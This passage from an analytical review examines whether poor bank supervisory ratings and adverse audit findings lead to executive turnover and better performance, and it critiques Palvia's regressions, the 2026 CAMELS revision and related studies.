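
- 1.28 for each notch by which the management rating is worse.
- 1.14 for a downgrade of one notch in the previous quarter.
- 1.14 for an examination in the previous 18 months.

The reported t-statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.22 to 1.35 for the first estimate. The estimate for examinations is the least secure, with an interval that starts barely above 1. It is also the hardest to interpret, because examiners started with the banks they already suspected.

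An odds ratio of 1.28 raises the probability of turnover by slightly less than 28 percent, not by 28 percentage points. The next table applies the ratios to the average turnover rate. It is illustrative, since each bank has its own baseline and a poorly rated bank usually starts above the average.

| Situation | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a change in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average bank-quarter | 1 | 8.5% |
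| Recent examination, compared with none | 1.14 | 9.6% |
| Rating one notch worse for some time | 1.28 | 10.6% |
| Rating one notch worse since last quarter | 1.28 × 1.14 = 1.46 | 11.9% |
| Rating two notches worse since last quarter | 1.46 × 1.46 = 2.13 | 16.5% |

In the model, a new downgrade has two effects, one from the worse rating and one from the downgrade being recent. Together they raise the probability of an executive change that quarter from 8.5 to about 12 percent. A simpler linear model that Palvia runs as a check gives a similar increase of 3.9 percentage points. The effect of recency then disappears, while the effect of the worse rating remains. Over a full year, the chance of at least one executive change would rise from about 30 to about 37 percent if the quarters were independent.

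Even if the whole association is causal, about 70 percent of the executive changes in the quarter after a downgrade would have happened anyway. Roughly one downgrade in 30 would produce an additional change within that quarter, and the officer who left might be the head of lending rather than the chief executive.

A management rating one notch worse is associated with about as much extra turnover as a fall of two to three percentage points in return on assets, a large fall for banks that earned 0.77 percent on average. But the model as a whole predicts departures poorly. Its pseudo R-squared, a rough measure of fit, rises only from 3.55 to 4.07 percent when Palvia adds the three supervisory factors. The data don't include most of what determines whether an officer of a small bank leaves in a given quarter, such as age, health or a better offer.

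### Do supervisors cause the departures?

Suppose the directors of a small bank discover in March that its president has been lending to his friends on easy terms, and they quietly start looking for a successor. Examiners then find the same loans and downgrade the bank's management in June, and the president leaves in August. In the data, his departure follows the downgrade, even though the examiners did not cause it.

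Palvia tests whether directors and examiners are just reacting to the same problems. If they are, some boards should act before the examiners and some after, so departures should be about as common in the quarter before a downgrade as in the quarter after. Palvia reports that they are much more common after it, but gives no figures. In a related test of how long banks go before changing executives, a downgrade brings the change sooner. This effect lasts about three quarters and is strongest in the first quarter.

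The test is less convincing because departures could cluster after downgrades even if supervisors had no influence, for two reasons. First, a board that acts early can prevent a downgrade. If the directors in the example had dismissed the president in March, the examiners would have found a new president and a board that had dealt with the problem, and they might well have left the rating alone. There would then have been no downgrade for the departure to precede. Second, replacing an executive takes months, so a board that decides at the same time as the examiners will usually act after the downgrade.

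The bank effects do not solve this problem, because they remove lasting differences between boards, such as one bank having stricter directors than another, but not changes within a bank, such as its directors losing patience. Palvia acknowledges in a footnote that the results "do not definitively establish" that oversight causes turnover, but argues that using earlier ratings makes the reverse explanation much less likely. Palvia also cites the banks' subsequent profits as support, though that inference has its own difficulties.

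When Palvia splits the decade into three periods, the associations keep the same direction but become statistically weaker after 1988, perhaps because the samples are smaller. Examiners may also have had more influence in the late 1980s, when bank failures were rising and directors could more easily believe a warning from Washington.

Poor ratings probably do cause some executives to be replaced. Directors of a bank with $35 million in assets are often local business people who meet once a month and rely on its president for information. Examiners spend days in the loan files and then explain their findings to the board. But the estimate of about 3.4 extra changes per 100 downgrades is probably closer to an upper limit than a midpoint, at least for small banks in that decade, because shared knowledge can only inflate it.

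### Evidence from other banks

*Grading bank managers* looks at chief executives rather than at any of three officers, and finds that at poorly performing banks, a better management rating lowers the probability that the chief executive leaves. This is consistent with boards using the rating as a second opinion. When profits are poor, directors have to decide whether the chief executive or the economy is to blame, and a good grade from people who examine many banks is a reason to keep the chief executive. The paper interprets the result as an incentive for executives who worry about their careers to seek a good grade. It has the same problem as Palvia's study, because directors may rate their chief executive highly for the same reasons the examiners did.

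Earlier research suggests the same, but the evidence is less direct. In 1993, Houston and James compared what regulators do at banks with what private creditors do at other companies. A lender to a struggling manufacturer can demand new management in exchange for more time to pay. Insured depositors have little reason to make such demands, so supervisors may do it instead. In a 1995 study of large bank holding companies for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Prowse argued that regulators were the main check on managers, because the law made hostile takeovers nearly impossible and bank boards were slow to dismiss anyone. Palvia cites both studies as implying that oversight drives turnover at banks.

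A 2004 study of savings institutions by Cook, Hogan and Kieschnick raises a different concern, that supervisors may merely do the board's job for it. Directors who expect an examiner to deal with a bad chief executive can avoid confronting the executive themselves. In Palvia's model, however, profits still predict departures after the ratings are included, which they should not do if supervision replaced boards. Their coefficient shrinks by about a quarter but remains highly significant, so boards at these small banks still seem to have punished poor results themselves.

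*Who Disciplines Bank Managers?*, by Schaeck, Čihák, Maechler and Stolz, is the study least favourable to supervisors. They compiled their own record of executive turnover at US banks to examine the roles of shareholders, creditors and regulators in dismissals. Executives were more likely to lose their jobs if the bank was risky, made losses or cut its dividend, all of which owners and lenders can see without an examiner's help. Dismissal is also a narrower measure than Palvia's, which includes retirements and deaths, so both studies could be right if supervisors mostly hasten quiet exits.

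Palvia's later study found a link between poor ratings and executive turnover only at banks with more independent boards, which suggests another reason the results differ. An average across all banks may combine a sizeable effect at banks where directors are free to act with no effect at banks where the chief executive controls them.

### What examiners know that directors might not

How much supervisors can influence a board depends partly on how much of a rating is new to its directors.

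Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, study the confidential ratings that the Federal Reserve gave 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 2005 and 2023. These ratings are separate from CAMELS and have different components, but they also combine financial condition with a judgement of how well managers control risk. A model that uses earlier ratings, financial accounts and market data explains 70 to 80 percent of the variation in the ratings, and the rest comes from examiners departing from what the model predicts.

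Examiners' grades depart further from the model's prediction after on-site examinations, when examiners can question managers and read internal files. This difference is concentrated among privately held companies, about which the public knows least. Examiners who work more than 50 miles from a company stay closer to the prediction. These differences are small, around 0.03 of a grade, or 12 to 15 percent of the average departure. But they fit the idea that the departures are not only noise, and that examiners learn things on site and use them in the grade.

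The figure of 70 to 80 percent may overstate how much an outsider could work out, because the model uses earlier ratings that the public never sees. But the remaining 20 to 30 percent is not all information about the bank. Beyhaghi and colleagues find that some examiners are persistently tougher than others, and that average toughness varies over time, with the most lenient ratings during the 2008 financial crisis and the strictest in 2014. The same chief executive could therefore get a different grade from a different examiner, or from the same examiner a few years later.

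A supervisory rating one notch worse than a statistical model predicts is associated with a 5.9 percent fall in a bank's assets, slower lending and more capital, even after controlling for how strict the examiner usually is. Directors and managers evidently respond to bad ratings, but they may find it easier to shrink the bank than to replace the person who runs it.

This evidence does not show that examiners know more than the board. Beyhaghi and colleagues compare the ratings with information available to markets, whereas directors have access to the bank's internal reports. An examiner's findings should contain few surprises for a well-run board. They are likely to be most informative when directors are inattentive or the chief executive filters what reaches them, but such boards are also the least inclined to act.

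### What supervisors do as a bank fails

If supervisors routinely pressed for new management, they should press hardest at banks close to collapse. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of every US commercial bank examination from 2000 to 2023 to describe how supervisors treat such banks. Ratings predict failure within a year with high accuracy. As failure approaches, examinations more than double in frequency and length. Examiners make banks restate their accounts, and these restatements can explain up to half of the fall in a bank's capital over its last five years. More than 80 percent of failed banks had previously received a public enforcement action, compared with 35 percent of other banks.

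Replacing executives is not among the main activities they describe. The supervisors' final measure is to close the bank, usually by selling it to another one, and its leaders then generally lose their jobs. Palvia's study largely misses these departures because it excludes the last year before a bank fails.

Correia and colleagues also have a source of variation in strictness that is unrelated to the bank's condition, which the turnover studies lack. At some state-chartered banks, federal and state examiners take turns leading the examination, and earlier research found that federal examiners give the same bank worse ratings. Whichever agency happened to be in charge as the 2008 crisis began affected how strictly a bank was supervised for years afterward, because overstretched supervisors then concentrated on the banks they had already marked as troubled.

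The banks that drew the stricter supervisor were more likely to be downgraded. They admitted more losses, paid out much less in dividends and cut their lending. Their chance of failing during the crisis was 3.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4 percent in the sample, and they closed about a year sooner. So strict supervision changes what happens to banks, and shared knowledge between examiners and directors cannot explain the result here.

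The same method could settle much of the argument about turnover. A researcher with the supervisors' records could compare how often banks replaced their chief executives, depending on whether they happened to have a federal or a state examiner at the start of the crisis. If strict supervision leads to replacements, banks with the stricter federal examiners should have had more of them. The researcher would also have to count closures, because a stricter supervisor may remove a chief executive by closing the bank before its board acts.

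### The 2026 revision of the management rating

The studies of turnover describe a rating system that American regulators are now changing. In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed a revision that would reduce the weight of the management rating and generally tie poor ratings to material financial risk.

Under the proposal, examiners would no longer grade a bank on whether it has capable deputies and a succession plan. They could consider factors outside the official list only in exceptional circumstances or where business practices have evolved, and would have to explain why. Weaknesses in risk management that had neither damaged the bank's finances nor created material risk could not by themselves justify an overall rating of 4 or 5.

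The council also asked whether to go further and make it rare for management to receive a poor rating when all the other components are satisfactory. Such a rule would nearly eliminate cases in which examiners mark management down before problems appear in the accounts. In the other direction, the council asked whether examiners should consider if directors are susceptible to "dominant influence or concentration of authority", which would cover boards that are afraid to contradict the chief executive.

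Supporters of the change argue that the present system punishes banks twice for the same flaw. If examiners find a problem with how a bank manages its cash, they can lower its liquidity rating and then its management rating for allowing the problem. Brendan Clegg, a lawyer who used to work at the OCC, told Alix (2026), in *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*, that he had seen the management rating get undue weight. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, thinks the proposal does too little about double counting. The Bank Policy Institute would abolish the management rating, which is the only grade expressly about the people in charge, or replace it with one for operational risks and internal controls that affect a bank's finances.

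The FFIEC also cites research in which downgraded banks lent less. It reasons that if a bank was downgraded over paperwork, borrowers got less credit because of a problem that threatened nobody. This is plausible when the findings are trivial. The evidence that management has been the most influential component of the rating is weaker support for the change, because a component may be influential because it predicts trouble well.

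Critics reply that financial measures deteriorate too late. Bad loans and falling profits reflect decisions managers made years earlier, whereas poor controls are visible at once. In comment letters described by Jauquet and colleagues, some commenters object that the revision would replace forward-looking judgement with a lagging indicator. Mayra Rodríguez Valladares, a consultant quoted by Alix, worries that examiners could no longer raise the lack of a successor at a community bank. Without a successor, a board has a strong reason to keep a chief executive it no longer trusts.

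In *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, Rossi points to Washington Mutual, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, where weak risk management preceded collapse, and to Citi, which nearly collapsed. He would rate risk management separately and use that rating in pricing deposit insurance. His examples are all banks that failed or nearly did, so they cannot show how many others had equally poor controls without getting into trouble. *Grading bank managers* provides better evidence, finding in a large sample that management ratings predict failure and bad loans. The FFIEC concedes that ratings under the present system have been more informative about failure than balance sheets alone, and that its proposed changes could make them less informative, though it thinks this unlikely.

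Much will depend on the meaning of "material financial risk". Campbell (2026) reports in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the proposal left the term legally ambiguous. At Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, one examiner could have treated the falling value of its bonds as a material financial risk, while another could have waited until the losses appeared in the accounts.

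If the revision leads to fewer poor management ratings, it may also lead to fewer departures. By Palvia's figures, if examiners gave 100 fewer one-notch downgrades, there would be about three fewer changes among top officers in the following quarter, assuming the association is entirely causal and still holds at today's banks. The drop would be larger at banks with sound finances and doubtful management, since a bank in visible financial trouble could still get a poor rating. Directors of financially sound banks also have the least other reason to act.

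The final version that the FFIEC announced on 4 December keeps the basic structure of CAMELS. The council can only recommend the new system, so each agency that examines banks must adopt it before its examiners have to use it. The FFIEC announced no date for adoption.

Two of those agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, have already narrowed a related power. Their rule on "unsafe or unsound" practices, the usual ground for enforcement against a bank, took effect on 2 November, according to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). An imprudent practice now counts only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or poses a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency For Supervisory And Enforcement* (2026) notes that the rule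 defines financial harm in terms of capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, which is every component of CAMELS except management. An examiner who thinks a profitable bank has the wrong chief executive must now show how that person endangers one of the other five components, or the insurance fund, before calling the bank's conduct unsafe.

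## Do banks perform better after a replacement linked to supervision?

A fall in the number of officers examiners push out harms banks only if those departures helped them. Palvia finds that small banks whose supervisory record made turnover more likely earned somewhat more in the following years. But the test does not measure whether anyone at those banks left, and the gain may only be the recovery that usually follows a period of poor performance. Other studies avoid some of these problems, but they cover retirements, new appointments and dismissals at ordinary companies, not departures of bank executives whom supervisors helped to push out.

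### From ratings to later profits

The first half of Palvia's study, the logit model of turnover, estimated how strongly departures go with a bank's management rating, a recent change in that rating and a recent examination. The second half uses those three estimates, and nothing else from the model, to calculate a score s for each bank in each quarter:

log(s / (1 − s)) = 0.25 × management rating + 0.14 × latest change in rating + 0.13 × recent examination

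Palvia treats the score as the likelihood of turnover due to supervision. Actual departures would be a less precise measure because many have nothing to do with supervision, and profits after those departures don't indicate whether supervisors pick the right people.

A second regression then relates a bank's profit to its score some time before:

return on assets = c × score k quarters earlier + 0.6 × return on assets last quarter + controls + bank effect + quarter effect

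Palvia runs this for gaps of one, two, three and four years. The controls are size, growth, capital, liquidity and overdue loans.

The coefficient c is the difference in return on assets between an earlier score of 1 and an earlier score of 0. The difference is 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after one year, 37 after two, 26 after three and 24 after four. These are large differences for banks whose return on assets averaged 77 basis points. Palvia suggests that the first-year figure is the lowest because new managers need time to make changes.

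Palvia also uses this result to defend the first half of the study, arguing that if ratings merely coincided with departures that had other causes, the score should have no positive relation to later profits. This is right only if a change of management is the only thing that could produce such a relation.

### Banks that drop out of the sample

The four-year regression includes only banks that still exist four years later. The sample shrinks from about 58,100 observations for the one-year gap to about 50,100 for the four-year gap, and the missing banks are unlikely to be typical. Leaving out banks that failed makes supervision look more effective than it was, but leaving out successful banks that larger banks bought would make it look less effective.

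Palvia corrects for this with a two-step method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979. The first step estimates each bank's chance of surviving from its profits, its finances, the number of banks in its local market and the period. It then turns that chance into a number called the inverse Mills ratio:

inverse Mills ratio = φ(z) / Φ(z)

The bank's survival score is z, Φ(z) is its estimated chance of surviving, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The ratio is about 0.11 for a bank with a 95 percent chance of surviving and 0.80 for a bank with a 50 percent chance. A bank that survives despite a low estimated chance probably had some strength or luck that its accounts do not record. Adding the ratio to the profit regression keeps that hidden advantage from inflating c.

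Without the correction, c is 26, 57, 38 and 33 basis points for the four gaps. The correction lowers c by between a quarter and a third, to the figures given above. Including the missing banks would therefore, on balance, have made the results look worse.

The correction probably goes in the right direction, but its size is uncertain. Heckman's method is most reliable when the first step includes a variable that affects survival but doesn't directly affect profits. The only candidate here is the number of local banks, and competition from other banks usually does affect profits.

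### How large is the gain?

For a bank that examiners downgrade from 3 to 4, Palvia reports that return on assets is higher by 11, 21, 15 and 13 basis points after one, two, three and four years. For a bank downgraded from 1 to 2, the figures are 9, 16, 11 and 10. At the sample's average bank, which has $35 million in assets, 21 basis points is about $73,000 a year.

Dividing the figures for the downgrade to 4 by c gives a score of about 0.55. If that were a probability, more than half of such banks would change a top officer in a single quarter, whereas 8.5 percent of all banks did. The score is too high because Palvia leaves out the bank effects, which set each bank's baseline in the turnover model. Without them, even a bank with the best rating and no recent examination scores 0.56 by the printed formula.

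Palvia's eight published figures also seem to be miscalculated, because they all match what you get by treating the logarithm of the odds as the odds themselves. For a downgrade to 4 at a recently examined bank, the right-hand side of the formula, which is the logarithm of the odds, comes to about 1.27. The score should therefore be e^1.27 / (1 + e^1.27), or 0.78, but the published figure matches 1.27 / (1 + 1.27), or 0.56.

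Correcting the slip alone would make the gains look larger. But, more seriously, the published figures compare the downgraded bank with a bank whose score is zero, and no such bank exists. A recently examined bank that stayed at 3 scores 0.71. The downgrade raises the score by only 0.07, so the gain in profit is correspondingly smaller. The table shows this smaller gain, along with the gain from a rise of 3.4 percentage points in the actual probability of turnover, the rise that the first half of the study implies for an average bank in the quarter after a downgrade. All gains are in basis points.

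| Years later | Score rises from 0 to 1 | Palvia's figure for a downgrade from 3 to 4 | Same downgrade, compared with staying at 3 | Actual probability rises by 3.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 37 | 21 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 26 | 15 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 24 | 13 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The last column averages about one basis point, or $3,500 a year at a bank with $35 million in assets.

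The gain of one basis point is an average over all downgraded banks, most of which gain nothing because the downgrade does not change who runs them. If profits rise by 20 to 37 basis points at the three or four banks in 100 where it does, the average over all 100 is still only about one basis point. The small average is therefore compatible with a worthwhile gain of $70,000 to $130,000 a year at the banks that replace someone.

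That larger figure is an extrapolation, because scores in the data run from roughly 0.5 to 0.85 and no bank moved from 0 to 1. The score is also not a true probability, so a score of 1 does not mean a departure was certain. In Palvia's favour, c may understate the gain, because the regression holds the previous quarter's profit constant and so leaves out any improvement that had already appeared by then. If a gain lasted for years, its full size could approach two and a half times c.

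### A recovery that needs no departure

The second regression does not include actual departures. Two banks with the same ratings and examination dates get the same score, even if one dismissed its president and the other kept him. The regression therefore shows only that banks with poor supervisory records later earned a little more than their other characteristics would predict.

This can be treated as the effect of replacing executives only if ratings influence later profits solely through departures. But examiners who criticise a bank's lending may get the same officers to lend more carefully, and those officers may work harder because they fear for their jobs. The bank may also just recover from a bad year through regression to the mean.

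The controls do not fully rule out that last possibility. Suppose a bank earns 1 percent on its assets in four years out of five and loses 1 percent in the fifth, when examiners give it a higher, meaning worse, score. Its average return is 0.6 percent. In the regression, 0.6 of any deviation from this average carries over from one quarter to the next. Two years after the bad year, the bank is earning 1 percent again, but the regression predicts 0.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84 percent, which is 16 basis points too low. Because the bank's score was high two years earlier, the regression will tend to link the difference to the score, even if the same people ran the bank throughout.

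Because the link might be spurious, Palvia repeats the test, replacing the score with the ratings, downgrades and examinations themselves. Past downgrades are associated with worse performance, and recent examinations make no discernible difference. Past management ratings have a small positive effect, which presumably means that a worse grade is followed by slightly higher profits. Palvia concludes that turnover linked to supervision explains the improvement more than supervision itself does.

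This reply doesn't separate the two. The score consists entirely of the rating, the downgrade and the examination, so replacing it with these three gives the regression the same information in different units. One notch on the rating scale moves the score by only about 0.05, so a coefficient of 37 basis points on the score corresponds to about 2 basis points per notch. One would expect a small effect of ratings whether or not departures matter.

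The result for downgrades fits poorly with Palvia's account. In the first half of the study, a downgrade makes turnover more likely. If turnover then raised profits, past downgrades should be associated with better performance, but they are associated with worse performance.

A further check has a similar weakness. Palvia finds that banks with high scores are more likely to be upgraded later, and takes this as a sign that new managers fixed the banks' problems. But the score is highest at the banks with the worst ratings. These have the most room to move up, while a bank already rated 1, the best rating, cannot be upgraded, so the correlation would probably appear even if no officer left.

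Palvia's data record which banks changed a top officer, so the paper could have tested its view more directly by comparing those banks with similar banks that made no change. Boards that act may be more capable in other ways too, which would tilt the comparison in favor of banks that made a change. If those banks still did no better, that would be strong evidence against Palvia's view. The paper does not report this comparison, and without it the profit results only weakly support the idea that supervisors' pressure removes the right people.

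### When retirement age sets the date

Chief executive turnover at India's state-owned banks comes closer to an experiment. The chief executives retire at 60, an age the government sets for all its employees, so when they leave doesn't depend on how the bank is doing. Seniority largely determines who takes over, the outgoing chief has no say, and the successor learns of the appointment only about a month in advance.

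Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, 2019) used this rule to study 79 changes of chief executive at 21 banks between 2002 and mid-2013. They compared each bank in the quarter when a new chief arrived with the same bank in other quarters, and with state-owned banks that kept their chief in that quarter. Profits, bad loans and lending in the previous year did not predict a change, which supports treating the dates of these changes as unrelated to performance.

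New chief executives immediately set aside more money against loans that might go bad. These provisions rose by 1.1 percentage points from an average of 13 percent of income, and the increase lasted one quarter. Profit before provisions stayed the same, so profit after provisions fell by about as much as provisions rose.

Lending also shrank, by about 44 billion rupees on average over the first year. Sarkar and colleagues report this as a 7 percent fall relative to median lending. The fall is closer to 4 percent relative to mean lending, which is well above the median because of a few very large banks. The estimate is less certain than the one for provisions, since it only just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

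Sarkar and colleagues conclude that new chiefs behave like this to protect themselves from blame for loans they did not make and cannot yet judge. They also consider other explanations. New chiefs might exaggerate losses at the start to make later profits look better, which accountants call a "big bath". However, the extra provisions matched the following quarter's bad loans more closely than provisions normally did, so they seem to reflect real losses. New chiefs might also be honestly reporting losses that their predecessors hid. The researchers reject this because share prices fell by 1.7 percent relative to the market in the three days around the new chief's first results, whereas earlier studies found that investors welcome such honesty.

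The argument from share prices is not conclusive. Investors who learn that a bank has more bad loans than they thought may sell even if they value the information. But a lack of information seems to be part of the explanation, because outgoing chiefs made no such changes in their last year, and state-owned companies outside finance showed no similar effect when they changed chiefs.

None of the executives in the study were forced out, so it is about replacement in general. If a bank raises provisions and lends less after its supervisor pushes out the chief executive, it may only be doing what banks do after any change of chief executive. To credit the supervisor, researchers would have to show that the bank changed more than banks do after a routine retirement.

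The Indian results may also help explain Palvia's. A new chief who recognises losses early lowers profit for a quarter, but those losses cannot reduce profit again. Palvia's first measurement comes a year later, when recognising the losses early would no longer lower reported profit but would still benefit it.

The comparison has limits, because the retiring chief executives in the Indian study were usually no worse than their successors. A board that removes a chief executive for bad management can look for someone with different skills, including from outside the bank. The first year is likely to be cautious in both cases, but the Indian study cannot show what a bank gains by replacing a bad chief executive.

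### Appointees who worried European supervisors

Whether replacement helps depends partly on whether supervisors can recognise an unsuitable person. The ECB and national supervisors in the euro area, who work together through the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), routinely judge this in their fit-and-proper tests. *The importance of the SSM's fitness and propriety work for banks' performance* (van Breemen, Faella and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 15,537 appointees from 2014 to 2023 to examine what happened to banks that appointed people supervisors had concerns about.

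Banks that appointed people supervisors had concerns about went on to earn a lower return on assets. The relation was strongest for concerns about conflicts of interest and lack of experience. It came from appointees whose problems were serious enough for supervisors to ask for a remedy. After accounting for these appointees, milder concerns made no difference. Supervisors could apparently tell serious concerns from trivial ones, at least on average.

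Van Breemen and colleagues found harm to profits where supervisors made a recommendation that the bank was free to ignore, but not where they imposed a legally binding measure. They take this as a hint that problems get fixed quickly when supervisors are forceful, and note that the ECB now uses binding measures wherever the law allows.

Another possible explanation is that supervisors use binding measures for problems with a clear remedy, such as an outside post that the appointee can give up, and recommendations for vaguer ones, such as limited experience, which a bank cannot fix on command. If so, the problems themselves would explain the difference, and making every recommendation binding would achieve little. Testing this would require comparing similar problems that supervisors treated differently.

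Struggling banks may also find it hard to attract good candidates. A bank's existing trouble would then explain both the appointee's weaknesses and the later fall in profits. On the other hand, the study may understate how well supervisors judge people, because the candidates they reject never affect a bank's results. The ECB published the paper and has an interest in its own assessments being found useful, though the paper does not represent its official view.

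The ECB study is relevant to forced departures mainly because it covers the choice of successor. It does not cover what happens when supervisors remove someone who has run a bank for years.

### Dismissals at ordinary companies

Palvia also cites research on companies in general. Denis and Denis (1995), in *Performance Changes Following Top Management Dismissals*, found that operating performance fell sharply before top managers were forced to resign and improved substantially afterwards. After normal retirements, operating income rose only slightly.

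Comparing companies that dismissed their managers with companies whose managers retired normally cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new managers. Removing bad managers would lead to a larger improvement after dismissals, but so would regression to the mean, because companies whose managers retire normally have less to recover from. Later research on ordinary companies is divided over whether dismissals improve performance.

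Forced resignations were rare in the study, and outside forces, such as a large shareholder or an attempted takeover, caused them more often than a board's normal monitoring did. This is relevant to supervision because it means outsiders can bring about a departure that directors would not have chosen themselves, and performance often improves afterwards.

Unlike a bank supervisor, a large shareholder or a bidder makes money if the company's profits rise. Such outsiders can also push for changes well beyond the choice of manager. The companies in the study shrank their operations significantly after the manager left, and many became targets for further takeovers or similar deals. The new manager may have mattered mostly for being willing to close or sell the weak parts of the company. A supervisor that secures a resignation without a plan for such changes might see much less improvement.

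### Profit as a measure of safety

Supervisors' main job is to keep banks safe, and return on assets is a poor measure of a bank's safety. A bank can raise its profits for years by making risky loans at high interest rates. If those loans go bad, depositors or the deposit insurer may bear part of the loss.

Suppose a cautious bank earns 0.6 percent on its assets every year, and a risky one earns 1.2 percent in nine years out of ten and loses 8 percent in the tenth. The risky bank earns less on average, about 0.3 percent, and one bad year would wipe out its capital if that were less than 8 percent of assets. But if bad years occur at random, the risky bank has a 66 percent chance of avoiding one over four years, the longest gap in Palvia's study, and its return would then be twice the cautious bank's. A supervisor who replaced the risky bank's chief with a careful one would therefore usually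 seem to have made performance worse.

Provisions and capital create the same conflict on a smaller scale. Higher provisions reduce profit now but leave more to absorb losses later, so the cautious new chiefs in India may have made their banks safer even as investors marked down the shares. In Palvia's regressions, a bank with one percentage point more capital earns about one or two basis points less in the next quarter, other things being equal, which is about the size of the average gain linked to a downgrade. An executive who strengthened a weak bank's capital, as its supervisor presumably wanted, could cancel the improvement that Palvia was looking for.

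According to a survey by EconPol (2024), studies of supervisory boards' competence most often measure performance by profit, as return on assets or equity, though some use capital or bad loans. Many find that more competent boards are associated with higher returns, but this doesn't show whether those boards took more risk to get them.

Some of the studies of supervision do measure risk. The ECB researchers found that banks with appointees of concern tended to take less risk afterwards, probably because supervisors were watching them more closely. Their profits were lower even after allowing for the reduced risk. *Grading bank managers* links better management ratings to fewer bad loans and failures, and finds that the ratings are more informative about later performance when the economy is uncertain. That is some reason to think that examiners are judging how managers will cope with trouble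 and not only rewarding good results. But the paper does not track a bank's risk after an executive is replaced.

Even counting failures can mislead. Correia and colleagues found that stricter supervision made banks more likely to fail during the 2008 crisis and brought their closure forward by about a year. If supervisors had also replaced more executives at those banks, the count would have made the replacements look harmful. The deposit insurer's loss on each failed bank would be a better measure, since closing a hopeless bank early should limit that loss. None of these studies compares those losses between banks that replaced their leaders under pressure from supervisors and similar banks that kept theirs.

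## Do adverse audit findings cost executives their jobs, and do controls improve?

Finance chiefs of listed companies leave more often after an auditor reports weak financial controls. Chief executives are fairly safe when the accounts contain an honest mistake. Somewhat under half lose their jobs after deliberate misreporting, and nearly nine in ten do if the securities regulator names them as responsible. Controls do not reliably improve when a company hires a new finance chief, unless the newcomer is better qualified than their predecessor.

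### What a financial auditor can do

An auditor checks a company's annual accounts and gives an opinion on them. A clean opinion means that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. An auditor who finds one part wrong, or cannot check it, can give a qualified opinion, which approves everything except that part. If the accounts as a whole are misleading, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, generally refuses accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion, so a company facing one usually changes its figures, and the public never hears of the dispute.

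Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers to assess their company's financial controls each year. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on the controls, separate from its opinion on the accounts. Masli and colleagues (2016) explain in *IT-Related Deficiencies and CEO/CFO Turnover* that a single material weakness obliges the auditor to give an adverse opinion and identify the weakness. A company can receive an adverse opinion on its controls even if its accounts are correct.

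Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act requires an auditor that comes across lawbreaking to tell managers and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial. The auditor must report to the whole board if the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, managers fail to deal with it, and the auditor expects to depart from a clean opinion or resign as a result. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC. If the auditor sees no proof that the board has done so, it must send the SEC its own report within another business day.

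The auditor can also resign. The company must announce the resignation within four business days and say whether the two disagreed. The auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it accepts the company's account. Investors tend to assume that a resignation means something is seriously wrong at the company.

### How a finding reaches the boardroom

An auditor cannot dismiss an executive. It reports a material weakness first to managers and to the audit committee, the independent directors who hire the auditor and oversee its work. The committee can press the full board to act. Directors know that investors will read about the weakness in the annual report, so the board may soon have to explain publicly why the same people are in charge.

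If the company's published accounts turn out to be materially wrong, it must correct them in a restatement. Shareholders may sue, and the SEC may investigate. The SEC can seek fines and a ban on running any listed company, and the Justice Department can prosecute. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify the accounts personally, so investigators know whose conduct to examine first.

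### After a report of weak controls

The first year of section 404 was unusually useful to researchers because auditors had to examine the controls of every company above a certain size, whereas bank examiners go first to the banks they suspect. The requirement applied to financial years ending after 15 November 2004. Li, Sun and Ettredge (2010), in *Financial executive qualifications, financial executive turnover, and adverse SOX 404 opinions*, found that companies with adverse opinions for 2004 lost more finance chiefs in 2005 and were more likely to hire better-qualified replacements.

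These companies also had less qualified finance chiefs to begin with, so some boards may already have wanted a change, as with badly rated banks. Other boards may have acted when the auditor first warned the audit committee, months before the opinion appeared. A study that covers only the year after the opinion leaves out those departures.

Chief executives also sometimes leave after reports of weak controls. *The relationship between Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls over Financial Reporting and Executive Turnover* studies this in Japan, which introduced similar rules. Audit fees rose less, or fell more, when a company changed its chief executive after disclosing a weakness. The paper suggests that auditors see the change as the board's response to a loss of legitimacy. Auditors charge more for clients they consider risky, so their fees are some evidence of how risky they privately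 think a client is. But a struggling company may also replace its chief executive and negotiate a lower audit fee in the same year, which could produce the same pattern.

### After a restatement

A restatement is more serious than a report of weak controls because an error has actually occurred. A 2006 study by Desai, Hogan and Wilkins found that 60 percent of companies that announced restatements in 1997 or 1998 lost at least one top manager within two years, compared with 35 percent of companies of similar age and size in the same industries. If the restating companies would have lost managers at that lower rate without a restatement, then 58 percent of those that lost one (35 of every 60) would have done so anyway. The equivalent figure for small banks after a downgrade was about 70 percent.

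Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues (2006), in *A Changing of the Guard*, also used a matched comparison and found that chief executives and finance chiefs were more than twice as likely to leave after a material restatement as their counterparts at matched companies. Directors, including members of the audit committee, were about 70 percent more likely to leave. Audit committee members therefore have a personal reason to want sound controls, but also a reason not to want old accounts examined closely.

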